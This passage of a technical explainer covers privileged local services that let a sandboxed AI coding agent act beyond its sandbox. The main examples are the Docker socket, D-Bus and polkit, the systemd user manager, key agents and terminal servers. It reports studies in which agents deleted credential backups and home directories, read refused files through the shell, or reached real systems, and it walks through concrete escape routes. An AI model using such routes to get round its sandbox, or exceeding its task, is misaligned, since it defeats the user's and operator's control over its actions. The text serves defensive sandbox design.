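# Docker sockets and other privileged local services as ways out of an AI coding agent's sandbox

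## What does a coding agent's sandbox confine, and what does it leave outside?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits a project's files, runs the tests, installs packages and tries again when something fails. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Cursor are widely used examples. These agents act on real machines, often a developer's own laptop, so their makers offer a sandbox, which limits what a program can read, write, run or connect to. The operating system or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) enforces those limits. The host is the machine that the sandbox protects, including its files and accounts.

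A sandbox limits the program inside it but not the other programs on the computer. Modern computers run many programs in the background, and some of them have far more power than the user and act on requests from other local programs. An agent that can reach one of these can use it to do things on the host that the sandbox forbids. The best-known example is the background service that runs Docker containers.

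### How an agent's actions turn harmful

The language model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Built-in tools do common jobs such as reading or searching a file, and the harness can check each of these calls because its own code executes them. The shell tool runs any command, so the harness has the text of the command but cannot reliably tell what it will do. In both cases the agent works with the user's privileges and can in principle open anything the user can open.

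Most harnesses ask the user to approve risky steps. People tire of this, and Zhong and colleagues report that users end up approving everything blindly or switching the prompts off. A sandbox is meant to avoid this problem, because a command that cannot do much damage does not need a human's approval.

An agent can cause damage because of prompt injection, where it follows text in a file or web page as if it were an instruction from its user. It can also simply make a mistake. Sometimes the agent understands the task but, to finish it, does more than the user allowed.

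Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, and found the model at fault in 168 of them. A wrong action was involved in 130, instructions that the agent ignored or lost in 56, and prompt injection in 21, with some reports counted more than once. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the shell expands to the home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. The reports include only cases that someone noticed and chose to publish, so the proportions are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens. Successful injection is probably undercounted, because victims can't report a theft of credentials they haven't noticed.

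Overreach is easier to measure, because a tester can set a harmless task and watch what the agent does. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 such runs across 500 scenarios. One scenario asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only backup of production credentials; in the illustrated runs, three of the four products deleted the backup. Across the benchmark, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, while OpenHands, which stops to ask, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. On paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time when the prompt did not state what it was allowed to touch, and never when it did.

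A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), which adapts its scenarios to draw the behavior out, produced rates from 4.8% to 57.2%. The highest rate came from OpenHands with the model GLM-5, although OpenHands had looked cautious in the earlier study. Neither study's figures should therefore be taken as the rate in everyday work, but both show that agents exceed their task with no attacker present.

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic later explained that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models had been asked to break into systems, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary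 coding. They do show that a model pursuing its task can reach real systems when the boundary around it is missing.

The reason an agent takes a harmful action hardly matters to the design of a sandbox, which should restrict the agent whether it was tricked, careless or too eager. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, separates what a model is persuaded to decide from what happens when that decision reaches the operating system. A sandbox works on the operating-system side.

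### The kernel, and the programs that wait for requests

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware and manages programs' access to everything else. A process is a running program. To open a file or start another program, a process must make a request to the kernel, which normally allows or refuses it based on the user account the process runs under. Root is the administrator account on Linux and macOS, and the kernel allows almost all of its requests.

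A process sandbox adds rules for one process, and every process it starts inherits them. If the agent runs a test script and the script starts a compiler, the compiler is confined as well.

A daemon is a background process that does work for other programs. The system usually starts it at boot or login, so it does not descend from the agent's process and inherits none of the agent's restrictions. Other programs reach it through an inter-process communication (IPC) endpoint, which is any address where one local program accepts messages from another. On Linux and macOS, the usual endpoint is a Unix socket, which generally appears as a file. Linux also has "abstract" Unix sockets, which the Linux man-pages project's *unix(7)* (2026) describes as independent of the filesystem, so a sandbox rule about file paths does not cover them.

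Suppose a sandboxed process may not write outside its project folder but may connect to a certain socket. The kernel allows the connection without inspecting the messages sent over it. The process sends a request to the daemon at the other end, which writes a file elsewhere on the disk. The kernel allows the write because the daemon has permission to make it. The sandboxed process has therefore caused a change outside its folder, even though every permission check worked correctly. A privileged local service is a program like this daemon, which runs outside the sandbox and acts on requests using rights that the sandboxed caller lacks.

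### What each boundary shares with the host

Three kinds of boundary are in common use around coding agents. They differ mainly in how much of the host remains within reach.

| Boundary | Kernel | Files | Services on the host |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Process sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux | The host's | The host's own files, with rules about which paths are open | On the same system, and reachable unless a rule blocks the endpoint |
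| Container | The host's | A separate view, plus any host folder or socket that someone mounts into it | Out of view, except through a mount or a network connection |
| MicroVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly to hold one workload | Its own | Its own disk, plus any folder the user shares | Reachable only through the channels the operator sets up, including the network |

Process sandboxes and containers differ in degree. Bubblewrap, a process sandbox, uses namespaces, the same kernel feature that gives each container its own view of files, processes and network. In practice, a container starts with little of the host visible and someone adds to it, whereas a process sandbox typically starts with the user's real machine and removes access to parts of it.

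In both cases the host's kernel still handles requests from the confined code. Anthropic's guidance on secure deployment warns that a kernel vulnerability could therefore let the code escape. It also describes gVisor, a middle course that intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles most of them in its own program. A microVM goes further by running a separate kernel, but its security still depends on the hypervisor and the code that emulates hardware devices.

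Even a perfect microVM doesn't protect anything the user shares with it. In the microVMs that Docker offers for agents, the agent has full administrative control inside, and by default it can read and write the user's current folder. Users usually want the agent to edit their real files in place, but this means the microVM protects only the rest of the machine, not the project.

### Escape through a flaw, and escape by request

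Sandboxed code escapes when it reads, changes or runs something on the host that the sandbox was meant to deny it. The familiar kind of escape exploits a bug in the sandbox's boundary. For containers, such bugs have repeatedly been in runc, the small program that Docker and many other systems use to start them. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in runc up to 1.0-rc6, and in Docker before 18.09.2, that let code in a container overwrite runc on the host and so become root there. According to *CVE-2024-21626* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), runc 1.1.11 and earlier could give a container process access to the host's filesystem, and version 1.1.12 fixed this. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* announced fixes in November 2025 for three more possible escapes (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881), delivered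 in packages of runc 1.3.3.

A kernel flaw can also break the sandbox. *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, May 2026) warned of CVE-2026-31431, known as "Copy Fail", which attackers were already using. It affects almost all Linux distributions with kernels released since 2017 until the user installs a patched kernel. The flaw lets an ordinary local user become root and can break container isolation. Inside a microVM, an attacker who used it would control the guest's kernel but would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

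An escape by request needs no such bug. The sandboxed code sends a request to a privileged local service, which carries it out, and both the service and the sandbox boundary work as designed. Anthropic's sandbox documentation gives the standard example of the Docker socket, through which programs control the Docker daemon. A user who allows sandboxed commands to reach that socket has effectively given them control of the host.

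The host's files are no safer when a user has deliberately opened the socket, though that case could fairly be called a misconfiguration, with the word "escape" reserved for bugs. The practical difference is the remedy. An update closes a flaw in runc or the kernel, but a fully updated machine is just as open to an escape by request, because there may be nothing in the service to repair. Somebody has to remove the access or replace it with something narrower.

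### The confused deputy

The underlying weakness is older than containers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Its maintainers wanted it to record usage statistics in a file in that directory, so they gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX, including the company's billing records.

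The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held a license for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds it hard to blame anyone. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, before the compiler had any license. Making the compiler refuse names in SYSX would block legitimate uses, and a list of forbidden files would need revision whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license from the system, and had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. A confused deputy is a program led to use its own authority for a caller who lacks it.

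Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities. But some applications needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file already took fourteen logical operators to write down. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, so a user without a capability for the billing records could not have directed output there.

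The compiler's license is an example of ambient authority, which is power a program has because of the account it runs under or where it is installed. The system applies that power to whatever the program requests. Hardy's paper does not use the phrase, but later accounts do, including the summary in Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy*.

Many local services authorize requests by checking which user account the caller is running under, either through the permissions on the socket file or by querying the kernel. This check made sense when a program running as Alice was doing what Alice wanted. But a coding agent on Alice's laptop also runs as Alice, as does each command it starts, including one it picked up from a stranger's web page. A service that checks only the account cannot tell whether a request came from the user or the agent, or whether the calling process is sandboxed,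 so it may give that process access that the sandbox had removed.

Hardy's story doesn't match this case exactly. His compiler was given a misleading file name, whereas a daemon that accepts requests from Alice's account applies its rules correctly. Those rules treat confined and unconfined processes as the same caller.

The agent can also be a confused deputy, and here the parallel is closer. It acts with the user's authority while reading text from people who don't have that authority. Rashidi points out that a language model receives a user's instruction and the contents of a web page as the same kind of token, and nothing in its architecture distinguishes them. When a prompt injection leads to a call to a privileged service, the request passes through two deputies, the agent and the service, and neither can reliably trace it to its source.

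### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Agent products vary in how much they put inside the sandbox, and it is often less than the name suggests. Claude Code, whose public documentation on this is unusually detailed, has a built-in sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. It is off until the user turns it on, and then it covers shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, those commands can by default write to the working folder and a temporary folder, and can reach only the internet domains that someone has approved. They can still read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user adds rules to prevent it.

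The rest of the product runs outside the sandbox. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so the file-reading tool may be able to read a path that sandboxed commands cannot. Hooks, which are commands the user has set to run automatically at certain moments, run with the user's full access. So do local MCP servers, which are helper programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. A local MCP server that acts on the agent's calls with rights the agent's shell commands lack fits the definition of a privileged local service, in this case one that the agent product starts.

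The separation between tools and shell also causes the opposite problem, where a restriction on a built-in tool does not apply to the shell. Zhong and colleagues found this in 77 of their 290 reports. An agent that was refused a file through the tool could read it through the shell.

Shell commands can also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, subject to any approval the user's settings require. The user can also list commands that always run outside, which the documentation suggests for Docker because Docker commands do not work in the sandbox. On Linux, the filter that blocks Unix sockets is an optional extra. An administrator can close several of these gaps by requiring the sandbox and disabling retries outside it.

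A confined command might also escape the sandbox without messaging a service, by writing a file that an unconfined program later loads, such as a setting that defines a new hook. To prevent this, Anthropic made the sandbox block writes to Claude Code's own configuration and to certain Git and shell startup files, even in folders that are otherwise writable.

Other products handle sandboxing differently. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex CLI and Cursor turned a sandbox on by default but could fall back to running without it, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot offered one as an option, and OpenCode had none. The fallbacks exist because sandboxes interfere with work. The researchers counted 41 reports of sandboxes that suited the work badly, some because they blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor. They also found that repeated offers to rerun a failed command outside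 the sandbox push users to turn it off altogether.

A user who also wants to confine the file tools, hooks and MCP servers can put the entire agent behind one boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists options ranging from a wrapper that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the whole process, through containers, to a full virtual machine, and states that the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for unattended work. How well the larger boundary confines the agent depends on what else crosses it. Anthropic's deployment guidance recommends a container with no network and a single Unix socket mounted from the host. That socket leads to a proxy, which can restrict traffic to approved domains and add credentials that the agent never sees. A container with the Docker socket mounted looks much the same from the outside, but the Docker daemon behind that socket will do far more than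 the proxy.

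## Why does access to the Docker socket amount to control of the host?

When a developer types a Docker command, a small client program sends a request through the Docker socket to the Docker daemon, which normally runs as root on Linux. The daemon downloads the image (the packaged files that a container starts from), sets up the container's network and calls on other components to start the container. The daemon accepts requests over HTTP, the protocol that web servers use, so any program that can open the socket can send them. A rule that stops an agent from running the `docker` command therefore does not stop it from using the socket.

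### What the daemon will do for a caller

Developers usually want a container to work on host files, such as the source code they are editing, so Docker lets a caller share a host directory with a new container. The caller can choose any directory, including the root directory, which contains all the others. Docker warns that the container can then alter the host's files "without any restriction", and that only trusted users should control the daemon.

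The daemon does not check whether the caller has permission to open the directory, so a request from Alice's account can reach files that only root may read. Docker's documentation compares this to virtual machine software, which can also share the host's whole filesystem with a guest. The comparison is weaker when that software runs under the user's own account, because it can then share only what the user can already open.

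Linux divides root's powers into separate "capabilities", and Docker withholds many of them from a container by default, so root inside an ordinary container is much weaker than root on the host. This helps contain dangerous code if somebody else chose the container's settings. But code that can call Docker chooses the settings itself, and as McCune points out in *An Introduction to Docker Security*, anyone who can run Docker commands can remove any or all of the layers of isolation.

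By default, Docker's API offers no way to grant only partial access. Docker's *Access authorization plugin* calls the default model "all or nothing", and this also applies to programs that contact the daemon directly. A monitoring tool that only needs to list running containers can therefore also create and delete them, unless an administrator adds a plugin that filters requests.

Programs that hold this power on behalf of other people need particular care. Docker gives the example of a web server that creates containers for its visitors. If the server doesn't check their input, a malicious visitor can make it create any container. A coding agent's harness is in the same position if it starts containers through the daemon and lets the model choose their settings. The agent then has no access to the socket, but the harness may pass its requests to the daemon, much as Hardy's compiler passed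 along the name of the billing file.

### Who can open the socket

On Linux, the permissions on the socket file determine who can connect. The daemon creates the file so that root and members of the `docker` group can use it. Many developers add themselves to this group after installing Docker, because otherwise they have to run every Docker command with administrator rights. Docker's instructions for joining the group include a warning that it "grants root-level privileges to the user".

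Security auditors treat membership in the `docker` group the same way. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes widely used checklists for configuring software safely. Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon* reproduces the CIS reasoning that membership alone is enough to gain elevated privileges, because a member can start a container that includes the host's root directory and change anything in it. CIS recommends removing untrusted users from the group.

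That remedy suits a server with many accounts better than a developer's laptop. The laptop may pass the check because its only user, Alice, is trusted, but an agent she starts from her terminal can also use the socket unless the sandbox blocks the connection. This is because Linux attaches group membership to processes, and a process passes it on to the processes it starts. Docker explains that permanent membership gives every process in the login session access to the socket. If Alice is removed from the group, programs that are already running keep their access, and she has to sign out completely before the change takes effect.

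Docker describes a stricter arrangement for workstations with a single user. The user stays out of the `docker` group and sets a password on it, then enters the password to open one terminal session that can use Docker. Programs outside that session can't open the socket, but background programs started in it keep their access after it closes. Docker says this is not a security boundary against malicious code running as the user, since such code could change a script or shell setting that the user later uses in the session. The warning applies to coding agents because their normal work includes editing scripts that the developer then runs.

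### One request, four resources

Suppose Alice runs a coding agent on a Linux laptop with the standard Docker daemon. Her process sandbox lets the agent change files only in the project folder and blocks it from reading the folder with her private keys. She lets the agent connect to the Docker socket because the project's tests need a container. The table compares what the agent's own process can do with what the daemon can do at the agent's request.

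| Resource on the host | What the agent's process may do | What the daemon may do for it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Alice's private key for logging in to servers | Nothing, because a sandbox rule closes the folder | Share the folder with a new container, where the agent's code can read, copy or replace the key |
| A system file that lists the machine's accounts | Read it | Give a container write access to it, with root's rights |
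| Another container, which runs a database | Use whatever the database offers over the network, if the sandbox allows it | Stop or delete the container, run programs inside it or copy files out of it |
| The project folder | Read and change it | The same, though the container may leave behind files that belong to root |

In the first row, the daemon undoes a restriction that Alice set deliberately. In the second, it gives the agent more power than Alice's own account has, so a sandboxed agent with the socket has more authority than an unsandboxed agent running as Alice without it. The last row is the only one where the daemon adds little to what the agent already has.

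A tool that monitors the agent's process for suspicious file access would miss most of an escape through the Docker socket, because the reading and writing is done by the daemon and the container it starts, both of which run outside the sandbox. The tool would record the agent's process connecting to a socket and exchanging some data.

The result is similar if the agent works inside a container and Alice mounts the Docker socket into it. The daemon still runs on the host, so a container it starts for the agent runs beside the agent's own container, and the folders it shares are the host's. The CIS checklist also covers this case. According to Tenable's *5.32 Ensure that the Docker socket is not mounted inside any containers*, a mounted socket effectively allows "full control of the host".

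### Why a read-only mount does not help

A container can make every call in the Docker API through the socket even when the socket is mounted read-only, so Datadog's *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them* counts a read-only mount as a failure of its security check. Some people mount the socket this way in the mistaken belief that the container can then read Docker's state but not change it.

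A container can still send requests to the Docker daemon when the socket is mounted read-only. People assume otherwise because a socket looks like a file. The read-only mount stops the container from deleting the socket file or changing its permissions, but it does not block messages sent through the socket, because they change nothing on the disk. The Linux man-pages project notes that connecting to this type of socket requires write permission on it. That permission belongs to the socket itself, and a read-only mount does not change it. Once a program has connected, the daemon receives its requests as it would from any other client.

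A program limited to read-only requests could still get sensitive data. Some of these requests return the settings of other containers, which often include passwords, and others can copy files out of a running container.

A container can also get access to the socket when someone mounts a directory that contains it, even if they never name the socket itself. Datadog's check therefore fails any container that mounts the host's root directory or either of the system directories where the socket normally sits. The check exempts Datadog's own monitoring software, which mounts the socket by design. Such a tool is itself a privileged local service, and an agent that could get it to pass on requests would not need its own access to the socket.

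### Rootless mode lowers the ceiling to the user's account

Docker can run without root. Docker's *Rootless mode* explains that the daemon and its containers then run inside a user namespace, a kernel feature that lets a process appear to be root inside the namespace while the rest of the system treats it as an ordinary user. McCune demonstrates this with a container whose process appears as root from inside but belongs, on the host, to the ordinary user who installed rootless Docker.

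An older option, user namespace remapping, maps root inside a container to an unprivileged account outside it, which makes it harder for hostile code in the container to harm the host. It does not make access to the socket harmless, because the daemon itself still runs as root.

Rootless mode protects the system file in Alice's example, because a daemon running as Alice cannot change it. Her private key, browser data, saved passwords for her cloud accounts, and any containers she runs under the same daemon are as exposed as before. A rootless socket gives almost no new access to an agent that already runs without a sandbox, but a sandboxed agent can use it to regain the access to Alice's files that the sandbox took away.

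The security benefit of rootless mode therefore depends on what the machine is for. On a shared server, it prevents one user's agent from taking over everyone's data. On a personal laptop, it helps less, because the system files are replaceable and most of the valuable data is in the user's account.

The rootless daemon also has to replace the system-wide one. Docker recommends disabling the system-wide service before setting up the rootless one, and warns that the machine is still running Docker as root until the user does so. If Alice skips that step and stays in the `docker` group, the agent can still reach the daemon that runs as root.

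Docker's guide to group access recommends rootless mode for stronger isolation, but Docker Desktop on Linux uses a virtual machine instead. In that product's FAQ, Docker argues that rootless mode lets ordinary users reach parts of the kernel that kernel developers never expected them to use, which has led to vulnerabilities. The two positions are compatible because the guide is about the daemon's authority and the FAQ is about attacks on the kernel. Neither rootless mode nor the virtual machine protects the user's own files from a caller if the daemon can share them.

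### Docker Desktop puts the daemon in a virtual machine

On Macs and Windows PCs, most developers run Docker through Docker Desktop, which keeps the daemon and its containers inside a small Linux virtual machine. According to Docker, a container running as root on a Mac does not have root access to the Mac. A caller who controls the daemon can take over everything inside the virtual machine, including all the containers and their stored data, but the virtual machine limits how much of the host the caller can reach.

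The remaining way to the host's files is file sharing, in which a program on the host, called a file server, passes files into the virtual machine. Docker's *Platform FAQs* states that the file server runs as the Docker Desktop user, so even a container running as root can open only the host files that this user can open. Rootless mode likewise limits a container to the user's own access.

According to Docker's FAQ, a container can see a host file only if the Docker Desktop settings share the file's folder and someone explicitly mounts that folder into the container. An agent with access to the socket can mount the folder itself, because whoever creates a container chooses its mounts. The other condition depends on the list of shared folders, which Docker says includes `/Users` by default. That folder holds every user's home folder on a Mac. A user who cuts the list down to the project's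 folder removes most of what an agent could gain through the daemon.

macOS adds a check of its own. If a container receives the whole home folder, the Mac may ask whether Docker can have access to personal areas such as Downloads or Reminders. The question concerns Docker rather than the agent, so a developer who uses Docker every day could easily approve it without realizing where the request came from.

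On a Mac, Docker Desktop places its socket in the user's home folder and creates a link at the traditional system location only if the user turns that option on. A sandbox rule that blocks only the traditional location may therefore miss the socket.

On Windows, the virtual machine does not protect the host from Docker Desktop's "Windows containers", which hold Windows programs instead of Linux ones and run directly on the host. Docker's *Understand permission requirements for Windows* warns that if someone enables them during installation, members of the `docker-users` group can become administrators of the machine. Windows containers are available only when Docker Desktop is installed for all users, and an organization can turn them off with an installer option.

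The same Windows documentation describes a privileged helper that works very differently. The all-users installation of Docker Desktop adds this helper, which runs with system-level rights, because some features need them. The helper accepts only a short list of tasks, such as starting or stopping Docker's virtual machine. That machine's name is hardcoded in the helper, so a caller cannot use it to control any other virtual machine. The helper could still contain bugs, but a caller who uses it as intended gets only those tasks. The Docker API is far more useful and far more dangerous because the caller decides what the container will contain and which host folders it can access.

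Organizations with a Docker Business subscription can also turn on Enhanced Container Isolation, which is off by default. It gives each container a user namespace inside the virtual machine, so even a container with extra privileges cannot use them on the virtual machine or the daemon.

### CVE-2025-9074: the API without the socket

Keeping the socket file out of a container does not always protect the host. In August 2025, Docker disclosed a flaw in Docker Desktop, CVE-2025-9074, that let a malicious container reach the Docker Engine (the daemon and its API) and start more containers even when nobody had mounted the socket. This could give the container unauthorized access to the user's files on the host.

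GitHub's *GHSA-4XCQ-3FJF-XFQW* (2025) describes a flaw in Docker Desktop that let Linux containers reach the Docker API over its private network by default. The flaw was present whether or not the user had turned on Enhanced Container Isolation or opened the API to other programs on the machine. Through the API, a container could control other containers, create new ones and manage images. In some setups, such as Docker Desktop on Windows with the Windows Subsystem for Linux, it could also mount the host's drive with the rights of the user running Docker Desktop.

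GitHub's record rates the flaw critical. TechRadar's *A critical Docker Desktop security flaw puts Windows hosts at risk* reports a score of 9.3 out of 10 and credits researcher Felix Boulet with finding it. The Canadian government's Cyber Centre lists all versions before 4.44.3 as affected in *Docker security advisory (AV25–546)* (2025). Docker released the fix in that version on August 20. When the Canadian advisory came out a week later, there were already reports of public code demonstrating the attack.

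This was a bug, and an update fixed it. But the bug only let the container reach the API. From there, the container could make the same requests as any legitimate caller, and the daemon would carry them out. A developer who ran an agent in a container without the socket would still have been exposed.

Docker has since fixed other flaws in the services around its containers. Two of them, CVE-2026-5817 and CVE-2026-5843, let code in a container run on the host through Docker Model Runner, a component that runs AI models on the user's machine. Docker fixed them in April 2026, in versions 4.68.0 and 4.71.0. Enhanced Container Isolation can restrict which Docker commands a container may send through a mounted socket, but this protection silently stopped working in version 4.46.0, which ignored the configuration. Docker corrected this in version 4.47.0 in September 2025 (CVE-2025-10657).

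### Docker APIs open to a network

The daemon can also accept requests over a network, and some administrators use this to control Docker on another machine. Very early versions listened on a network port that only programs on the same machine could reach. Docker moved to a Unix socket in version 0.5.2, partly because a web page could trick the user's browser into sending requests to that port. File permissions can also restrict a Unix socket to certain users.

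An administrator who opens the Docker API to a network without authentication gives everyone on that network the authority of the `docker` group. If the address is public, that could include anyone on the internet. McCune warns that whoever connects to such a port controls Docker and can probably become root on the machine.

Docker now requires encryption and certificates for network access. According to its documentation, the daemon will not start if an administrator exposes the API over unencrypted HTTP. The documentation also recommends making even a protected API reachable only from a trusted network. Docker Desktop still has a setting for older clients that opens the API on the local machine without encryption. This setting exists only for one type of Windows installation, is off by default, and carries a warning that it can allow attackers to run code remotely.

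Docker points out that a firewall around the host can stop other machines from reaching the API while containers on that host still get through. An agent in one of those containers might therefore reach the daemon even if its operator believed the firewall prevented this.

### Other container services with similar power

Blocking Docker's socket may not be enough to protect the host. The Docker daemon relies on another daemon, containerd, to manage running containers, and McCune lists containerd's socket as another local entry point. Ordinary users cannot normally open it, but both sockets are under the same system directory, so mounting that directory into a container exposes both.

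BuildKit, the component that builds Docker images, also runs containers during builds. Running a container with elevated privileges normally requires permission from both BuildKit's configuration and the user who starts the build. The standard Docker API lacks this kind of check. In BuildKit 0.12.4 and earlier, a flaw (CVE-2024-23653) let a caller bypass the check and run a container with elevated privileges. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.12.5, released on January 31, 2024.

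Podman is an alternative to Docker that people often run without root. It can also offer an API through a socket, and its documentation warns that this API lets a caller run any code as the user who started the service, "with no ability to limit or audit this access". File permissions normally let only that user connect, which keeps out other people but not the user's own coding agent. The documentation strongly advises against offering the API over a network, and notes that even a port limited to the local machine is open to anyone with access to that machine.

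Canonical's LXD manages containers that behave like complete Linux systems. Canonical's *Security* describes a daemon that runs as root and accepts requests from members of the `lxd` group. A caller with access to its socket can attach the host's files or devices to any container. Containers are unprivileged by default, which protects the host from code inside them, but the caller can change this and other security settings. Canonical recommends giving access only to people the administrator would trust with root.

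Kubernetes runs containers across many machines. Programs send requests to its central API, and a program on each machine, the kubelet, starts the containers and has its own API. Unlike the standard Docker API, the central API can give each caller different permissions, but some permissions grant more access than they appear to. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that a user who can create a certain type of storage volume may gain access to the underlying host. Permission to forward requests to a machine also gives a user access to the kubelet's API, through which they can run commands in that machine's containers. Permission to start a workload in one area of the system gives indirect access to the passwords and keys stored in that area.

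Programs inside Kubernetes can also hold these permissions, through service accounts. Kubernetes recommends against giving powerful permissions to containers where possible, and otherwise suggests keeping them away from untrusted or publicly reachable containers. That advice clearly applies to a coding agent running in a company's cluster, since it executes code that nobody has reviewed. An agent on a laptop can pose a similar risk if it can read a file containing the developer's login details for the cluster. The machines at risk then include the company's servers, and the laptop's sandbox protects them only if it blocks access to the file or the connection to the cluster.

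## Which other Linux services can act for a confined program?

A Linux desktop runs dozens of background services besides the ones that manage containers, and many of them accept requests from any program in the user's account. Some run as root, so a request to them can change the whole machine. Others run as the user and cannot change system files but, like a rootless Docker daemon, they can restore a sandboxed agent's access to the user's files.

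| Service | Authority it acts with | Whom it normally obeys |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Services on the D-Bus system bus, such as software installers | Often root's | Callers that the bus policy admits and, for sensitive actions, that polkit approves |
| The systemd system manager | Root's | Root, and other users with polkit's approval |
| snapd, which installs snap packages | Root's | Root, and other users it has authorized; anyone for simple queries |
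| The systemd per-user manager | The user's | Any program in the user's account |
| Services on the D-Bus session bus | The user's | Any program in the user's account |
| Desktop portals | The user's | Sandboxed applications, often after the user makes a choice in a dialog |
| ssh-agent and gpg-agent | The user's private keys | Any program in the user's account, sometimes after a confirmation |
| Display, terminal and editor servers | The user's | Programs in the user's account that can connect |

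### D-Bus, polkit and systemd

D-Bus is the usual way for Linux programs to send each other requests. A program connects to a message bus, and the daemon that runs the bus passes its requests to the right service. Debian's *dbus-daemon(1)* describes two standard buses, one for the whole system and one for each user's login session. Services on the system bus manage things like network connections and software updates, and many run as root. The session bus connects the programs on one user's desktop, which may include a password store that unlocks when the user logs in.

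A sandbox that lets an agent connect to D-Bus exposes many services through one socket. Some may not be running yet, because D-Bus can start a service when a request for it arrives. PackageKit, a root service that installs software on many Linux distributions, works this way. Deutsche Telekom's *Pack2TheRoot (CVE-2026-41651)* (2026) therefore warns that a machine can have PackageKit even if it doesn't appear in the list of running processes.

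A policy on the D-Bus system bus sets who may send requests to which service. Early versions allowed every request that no rule prohibited, a fault described in a bug report titled *Default D-Bus system bus policy is allow*. Developers reversed the default, and each package now installs rules that allow the necessary callers to reach its services. These rules mostly identify callers by user account, so they give a sandboxed agent the same access as the user whose account it runs under.

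Many root services also consult polkit, a separate daemon that can approve a user's action, refuse it or ask for a password. Its rules often give more freedom to someone logged in at the machine itself, and an agent that Alice starts from her desktop terminal normally counts as part of her login. Deutsche Telekom's researchers became interested in PackageKit when they noticed that a Fedora workstation would install a system package without asking for a password. A program running in the logged-in user's session may be able to do the same.

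On most distributions, systemd is the first program the kernel starts, and it starts and supervises the others. Its system manager runs as root and normally requires polkit authorization for requests from other users. Each logged-in user has a separate manager, which runs background programs under that user's account. It accepts requests from any of the user's programs, including requests to start a new program.

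For a process sandbox, systemd's per-user manager is the nearest user-level equivalent of the Docker socket. It can run any program the caller chooses, normally without a password. That program runs outside the agent's sandbox because it does not descend from the agent.

### Key agents

ssh-agent keeps a user's private keys in memory, so that the user doesn't have to type a passphrase at every login to a server. A program sends it some data, and it returns a signature made with the key. gpg-agent does similar work for GnuPG, which people use to sign software and decrypt files.

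Neither agent reveals the private key when it signs something. A confined program can use the key only while it can reach the socket, so it can do less than someone who has a copy of the key. But in that time it may be able to log in to a company's servers as Alice or sign code in her name. The sandbox's network rules can prevent the login, which requires a connection to the server, but signing a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) requires no network access.

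Some users keep the key on a hardware device that must be touched before it signs. Apache Magpie is a framework that runs Claude Code's shell commands in a stricter sandbox than the default. Its *Sandbox troubleshooting* guide describes a setup with such a device, in which signing fails after about 15 seconds without a touch. A touch proves that somebody is present, but the device is usually a small USB one with no screen to show what it is signing. A developer who expects the agent to sign a commit could approve a different request that arrives at the same moment.

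### Display, terminal and editor servers

A display server draws windows and passes keystrokes to them. Under X11, the older Linux display system, a program that can connect to the server can usually read what the user types in other windows and send its own keystrokes, so it could type into a terminal outside the sandbox. Wayland has replaced X11 on many desktops and isolates programs from each other much better, but many desktops still run an X11 server for older programs.

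Terminal multiplexers such as tmux use a background server to keep a user's terminal sessions alive after the window closes. Any program that can connect to this server can type into those sessions. The text editor Emacs can also act as a server that runs editor code for its callers, and this code can start other programs.

These servers act only as the user, and they trust the user's account because they exist to let that person's programs work together. They are also easy to overlook, because an administrator who audits a machine for dangerous services will probably look for daemons that run as root, not for a terminal session that a developer opened last week.

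### Desktop portals

Flatpak distributes Linux desktop applications that each run in a sandbox. Services called portals give these applications access to some things outside it. For example, when an application needs to open a file, a portal shows the user a file dialog and gives the application access only to the file the user picks. The user's choice serves as permission, so the application does not have to be trusted.

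Flatpak also has its own portal that starts new processes for an application. MITRE's *CVE-2021-21261* (2021) explains that browsers such as Chromium use it to handle untrusted web pages in a stricter sandbox than the browser's. The portal is meant to give the new process the same restrictions as the caller or tighter ones. It makes this decision without involving the user, so safety depends on how carefully it handles what the application sends.

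### When a service's checks fail

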